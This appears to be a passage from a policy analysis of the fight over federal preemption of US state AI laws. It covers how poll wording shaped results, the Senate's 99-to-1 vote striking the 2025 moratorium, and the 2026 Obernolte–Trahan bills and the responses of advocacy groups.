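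The December poll is especially useful because Morning Consult, TechNet's pollster, conducted it for the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies. It gave a reason for each side, asking respondents to choose between letting states legislate "so they can address local needs and concerns" and prohibiting state AI laws "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations". In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57 per cent sided with the states and 24 per cent with prohibition. The question presented the arguments more evenly than TechNet's did, but it began by mentioning Trump's order. Morning Consult had found in November that 53 per cent of voters disapproved of Trump, so the mention may have increased support for the states.

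| Sponsor and dates | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, 22–24 November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71–29 for a national policy; no "unsure" option |
| Demand Progress, 24–25 November 2025 | Allow or forbid state AI laws | 52–35 for allowing them; 12% unsure |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Support or oppose preemption in a military bill | 57–19 against preemption; 24% unsure |
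| Tech Oversight Project, 17–19 December 2025 | Let states legislate or prohibit them | 57–24 for letting them; 18% unsure |

TechNet's survey found that respondents favoured national policy when the alternative was 50 separate policies. Demand Progress began its own survey the day TechNet's ended, and found that respondents favoured state laws when the alternative was a ban on them. Public opinion could hardly have reversed that quickly, so the difference probably came from the wording.

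### Statements that invite agreement

In Echelon's poll for Common Sense Media, 81 per cent of voters agreed that AI's advances were exciting but risky, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". When asked plainly about the provision, 59 per cent opposed it. The 59 per cent is the better measure of opposition to the moratorium, because the other question presented only the opponents' case and did not ask respondents to choose between two policies. Common Sense Media's announcement listed the 81 per cent above the 59 per cent.

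TechNet's survey included the same kind of statement. For instance, 63 per cent agreed that individual states should not control the development of AI products for the rest of the country. If both samples represented the same electorate, at least 44 per cent of voters would agree with both this statement and Echelon's, since 81 and 63 add up to 144. Voters can reasonably dislike both a ban on state laws and the prospect of California setting rules for everyone.

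Another TechNet statement said both that officials below the federal level "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to find security weaknesses and that they should not set "national security standards" for AI. Few people think that a city council should set national security standards, and 69 per cent agreed with the combined statement. TechNet's summary then reported agreement that state and local governments "do not have" the capacity, which is stronger than the "may not have" in Morning Consult's question.

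The Tech Oversight Project did something similar in two newer polls about a preemption bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In May 2026, it surveyed 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district and 637 in Trahan's. According to its *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), 56 per cent in Obernolte's district and 63 per cent in Trahan's opposed efforts to "weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk. That description leaves out any federal protection the bill might offer in exchange, and few people would want less protection from a catastrophe if they got nothing in return.

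### Letting states act until Congress does

The AI Policy Institute asked a question that helps to reconcile these results. The institute has a position of its own: its founder, Daniel Colson, created it to advocate oversight of AI, and it describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public is looking for regulation, in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. But on this subject it offered three options instead of two. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer web panels on 10–11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The results in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) were:

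| View of state regulation | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it until Congress passes federal legislation | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| Allow states to set their own rules | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| Do not allow it | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 18% |

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute adds the top two rows and concludes that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority. However, the 50 per cent who would let states act until Congress does can also be grouped with the 16 per cent who would bar them now. On that reading, 66 per cent would accept federal rules in place of state ones once Congress had passed a law. Excluding unsure respondents, the split is 77 to 23, almost the same as TechNet's final result. The match is partly luck, since the surveys were a year apart, but it shows how the same electorate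 could give both sides a majority.

Only 16 per cent clearly favoured stopping the states before Congress acted, as the moratorium would have done. Even TechNet's respondents seem to have had Congress in mind when they chose a national policy. In its November survey, 49 per cent wanted Congress to decide on AI laws and 17 per cent wanted the president to.

It is less certain that voters would accept preemption if it came with a federal standard. The institute's question implied but did not state that state authority would end when Congress legislated, and it had no option for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Demand Progress offered that option, and 53 per cent chose it, while 34 per cent wanted a single national standard with no further state rules. When told that the federal standard would include transparency requirements for major AI companies, 56 per cent still wanted states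 to be able to add to it. These questions came at the end of a long survey, after several about Republican tactics, and only about 1,500 of the original 2,257 respondents answered them. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat the institute's middle group as firm supporters of preemption.

### Awareness, votes and senators

Toscano and Bailey wrote that Americans were unaware of the provision when the House passed the bill. That is plausible, but they did not ask about awareness in their survey. The 27 per cent who were unsure may never have heard of the moratorium, or may have heard of it but not made up their minds. TechNet did not ask about awareness either, and Common Sense Media's announcement included no figure for it. Some of the recorded opposition was probably a first reaction to a survey question, and a campaign on either side might have changed it.

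The polls are also weak evidence about how people would vote. In Echelon's survey, 52 per cent said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15 per cent said more likely. Many of the 52 per cent may have opposed the bill already. In Demand Progress's poll, 46 per cent said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, and 30 per cent said more likely. Respondents to such questions consider one issue by itself, which voters seldom do in an election. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026, when AI was far more prominent, 1,502 registered voters ranked it last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so it had little reason to want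 that result.

It is even harder to establish whether the polls influenced any senator. Senators answer to voters in their own states, and a national sample of 1,022 averages about 20 people per state, far too few for Marsha Blackburn to learn what Tennesseans thought. Opponents in the Senate quoted the Institute for Family Studies' article in the Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, but the passage is about the state laws at risk, not the poll. The most useful figure for the opponents was probably Echelon's 50 to 31 among Republicans, because it gave Republican senators who already disliked the moratorium some assurance that their party's voters would not punish them for opposing it.

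## Why did the Senate vote 99 to 1, and did the result last?

By Saturday 28 June 2025 the moratorium had survived the parliamentarian's review, and its supporters only had to keep enough Republicans from voting to remove it, which was becoming harder. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and President Trump's former press secretary, had written to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, they supported the budget bill but not a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, and the legislature would not meet again for two years.

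### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On Sunday 29 June Marsha Blackburn, the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic, agreed a new text with Ted Cruz. It cut the term from ten years to five. It also listed kinds of state law that would be exempt, including laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's rights over their name, voice and likeness. Blackburn hoped the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

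A listed law would be exempt from the moratorium only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on the technologies the moratorium covered. At 9.55 that evening, the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis of the new text, *The AI Moratorium*, in which Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition would probably defeat the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

Their main example was the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law on musicians' voices. If Tennessee tried to enforce the act against a company whose software clones a singer's voice, the company could concede that the act concerns voice rights, which the compromise listed as exempt, but argue that it burdens AI disproportionately because it targets AI almost exclusively and AI companies would bear nearly all of its cost. If a court agreed, the act would lose its exemption.

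Tennessee could argue that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, the common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely because a comma separated the condition from the whole list, and because the common law is so general that it hardly needs such a limit. They expected lawsuits even if Tennessee had the better argument. They also warned that some general laws, such as those on facial recognition and data protection, might lose an exemption they had under the previous text.

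R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text. It treated the new list as a clarification, since the moratorium already exempted generally applicable laws, and predicted that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI "without calling it such". That prediction does not explain what the burden condition would do to a law like the ELVIS Act. If the list only restated existing protections, Blackburn had gained little from the deal except a shorter term.

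### Monday 30 June

The next day, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) took the legal analysis to the Senate. It wrote to the party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, that recent laws on child safety and artists' rights "burden AI systems by design", because legislators had written them in response to AI. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI headed the list of signatories. FLI also signed, but the CAIS Action Fund is not listed. The others ranged from the NAACP and the Music Artists Coalition to the conservative Center for Arizona Policy.

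The signatories predicted that many states with AI laws would turn down their share of the $500 million, leaving the patchwork of state laws intact. This prediction was in tension with the letter's main warning, because the moratorium would not have blocked the laws that the coalition was trying to protect in those states.

MacKenzie's *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium* shows that ARI circulated the letter, referred readers to the Institute for Law & AI's analysis, and offered to put people in touch with parents who opposed the moratorium. In a statement from Common Sense Media (2025), James Steyer complained that Blackburn and Cruz had developed the text "without our input". His organisation had worked with both senators for years on children's online safety, and he thought the amendment would undermine that work. This must have been uncomfortable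 for Blackburn, who had made the deal partly to help a child-safety bill.

Conservative activists were also pressing Blackburn. At eight that morning Mike Davis, a lawyer for Trump who runs a conservative group called the Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. "We have to go in hard on this thing," Davis told him, according to The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. On the show, Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies, AP reported. He also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz. Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office too.

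Late on Monday Blackburn abandoned the compromise. Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already introduced an amendment to strike the whole provision, and Cantwell now introduced the same amendment with Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Early on Tuesday 1 July Cruz conceded and voted with 98 colleagues to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

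### Four Republican votes

Opposition to the moratorium was narrower than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Democrats and the independents who caucus with them held 47 of the 100 seats. The amendment to strike the moratorium needed a simple majority, and a tie would have defeated it. If all 47 voted for the amendment, it needed only four Republicans to pass. Woolf names Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as rebels, and Blackburn was the fourth.

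Nobody has published a count of how many Republicans would have voted to strike the moratorium if the result had been in doubt. Mark Beall, who lobbies on AI policy, told Woolf that in the early hours "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". After that, a vote for the moratorium would have put a senator on record against Republican governors and children's groups for no practical gain. Cruz had not changed his mind. He said on the Senate floor that China and "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased. Within days Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that wrote the original clause, promised to pursue preemption by another route.

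Supporters also faced a problem in the House, which would have to approve the Senate's changes. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would have voted no had she known. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her no vote would have defeated it.

### What changed Blackburn's mind?

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, thought that without Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI, Blackburn might have kept to the deal. The timing supports him, since she accepted the compromise when she believed it protected Tennessee's law and dropped it a day after lawyers explained why it probably did not. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), the groups had earlier brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian by warning that the whole broadband fund was at stake.

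But Bannon and Davis were applying pressure during the same hours, and no public evidence separates their effect from that of the legal analysis. The pressure and the analysis probably reinforced each other. The analysis gave Blackburn a reason to withdraw that was consistent with what she had said all along, and Bannon's audience made it politically risky for her to ignore it. Adam Thierer, whose side had lost, told AP that Republicans' "animus surrounding Big Tech" was "the differentiating factor".

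Davis's influence on Trump is harder to judge because the account comes from Davis himself. After the vote, the White House described Trump as "fully supportive" of the Senate's bill. Trump might have taken Davis's advice, or he might simply have cared more about the tax cuts than the moratorium.

The earlier objections from the Republican governors and the 40 attorneys general help explain why other Republicans joined Blackburn. A Republican who voted to strike the moratorium was siding with elected Republicans at home as well as with Democrats in Washington. But those objections came before the compromise, so they do not explain why Blackburn withdrew when she did.

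All of these campaigns benefited from the moratorium's breadth. Musicians, parents' groups, attorneys general and governors each had a law to defend, and most of those laws were unrelated to the risks the AI safety groups were founded to address.

### Would a narrower ban have passed?

Hashim therefore called the vote a victory for "anti-tech groups" rather than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium once she thought it would spare laws protecting children and artists, even though the compromise listed no exemption for laws on extreme risks. Hashim bet that the moratorium "would have passed" if it had covered only laws like SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on the most advanced AI models.

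The vote count gives his bet some support. Without Blackburn, the three other rebels and 47 Democrats would have produced a 50–50 tie, and the moratorium would have stayed in the bill. Johnson might have been persuaded too, since he had earlier complained that ten years was too long. But a narrower ban would have had fewer supporters. The small-business associations had complained about rules on automated decisions, and a ban on laws like SB 1047 would not have affected those rules.

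In late 2025, Republican leaders tried again, this time by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. Many of the same people objected. UnHerd (2025) lists Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Governor Sanders, alongside California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Republicans dropped the measure. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a later coalition letter, describes the measure as "near-identical" to the moratorium, so its failure mainly confirms that a broad ban was unpopular. Preemption was also harder to pass this way, because the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore at least seven Democrats.

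An idea closer to Hashim's narrow ban came up later. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud, while Trump still opposed safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act. Congress did not vote on a ban combining these positions either.

### The executive order

Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also revived a narrower version of the broadband condition, making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks.

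An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, raised this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also considered the order "fairly weak" without legislation. The White House seems to have recognized this limit, because in March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws.

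Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state before a judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI act, and in May 2026, before a court had decided either case, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but the act also faced other pressure, and Colorado's legislature had amended it before.

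### State safety laws and a federal offer

States meanwhile passed the kind of law that Hashim thought Congress would have been willing to block. California enacted SB 53, New York enacted RAISE, and Illinois followed in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, all three require companies developing the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. The laws require fairly little. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's by publishing a short, general document.

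All three states have Democratic governors, so these laws are weak evidence of what Republican senators would have defended in 2025. They did provide a model for federal legislation. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had backed the moratorium, and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Some of its transparency rules reproduce SB 53 almost word for word. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had motivated her to support the draft.

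The draft would apply its main safety rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized".

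Bullock thought courts would read the preemption more broadly than that. He cited a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court struck down the sales ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state child-safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock believed most of the AI safety community and many child-safety advocates would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

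### How the five groups responded

ARI opposed the draft most forcefully. Brad Carson called its preemption a "generational mistake" that would make the federal rules a ceiling on state protections. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. Before the draft came out, ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and other groups had gathered thousands of petitions there, according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*.

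Common Sense Media and FLI do not appear to have issued separate statements on the draft, but both had rejected the White House's preemption proposal in March. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), Steyer said that Congress could set a minimum standard but should not stop states from passing AI safety laws. Fairplay, which had helped lead the children's letter in 2025, objected in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Falls Short* (2026) that the draft did nothing about several harms that chatbots had already caused children. The CAIS Action Fund has no known public position on the draft.

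More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the draft, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. The opposition was still broad, but its argument had changed. In 2025 the groups had objected to giving up state authority and getting nothing in return. The Demand Progress coalition now acknowledged that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions" but objected to giving up state authority to get them.

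Obernolte and Trahan revised the bill in seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would preempt state laws on developers' duties in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Term | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, with conditional exemptions | Five years | None |
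| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years | Transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | The same areas, with stronger auditing and reporting rules |

The change divided the opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill because its preemption was narrower, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, published by Lori Trahan's office. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "meaningfully better" and "a step in the right direction", but said important issues remained. He did not endorse the bill in these comments, which appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that Trahan's office published.

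Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the revisions but was more critical. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would begin immediately, although the federal audit system would take years to build. The new bill also dropped the draft's three-year limit. Encode and ARI still shared some concerns but no longer gave the same overall verdict.

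Public Knowledge's change of position supports Hashim's view that the moratorium's breadth had held the 2025 coalition together. Once a bill left consumer and child-safety laws alone, the group was willing to let Congress override state laws on catastrophic risk. But the bill's sponsors won that support by offering federal rules on the same risks. Hashim's prediction was about a narrow ban without such rules, and Congress has still not voted on one.

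### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI laws. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

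Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act is moving towards the opponents' position. On 19 November Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Common Sense Media and the Demand Progress coalition had both asked for a federal floor. It is less clear that Jay Obernolte can accept one, because his office had promoted the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. If states could add stricter requirements, companies would again face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which rules were "more protective".
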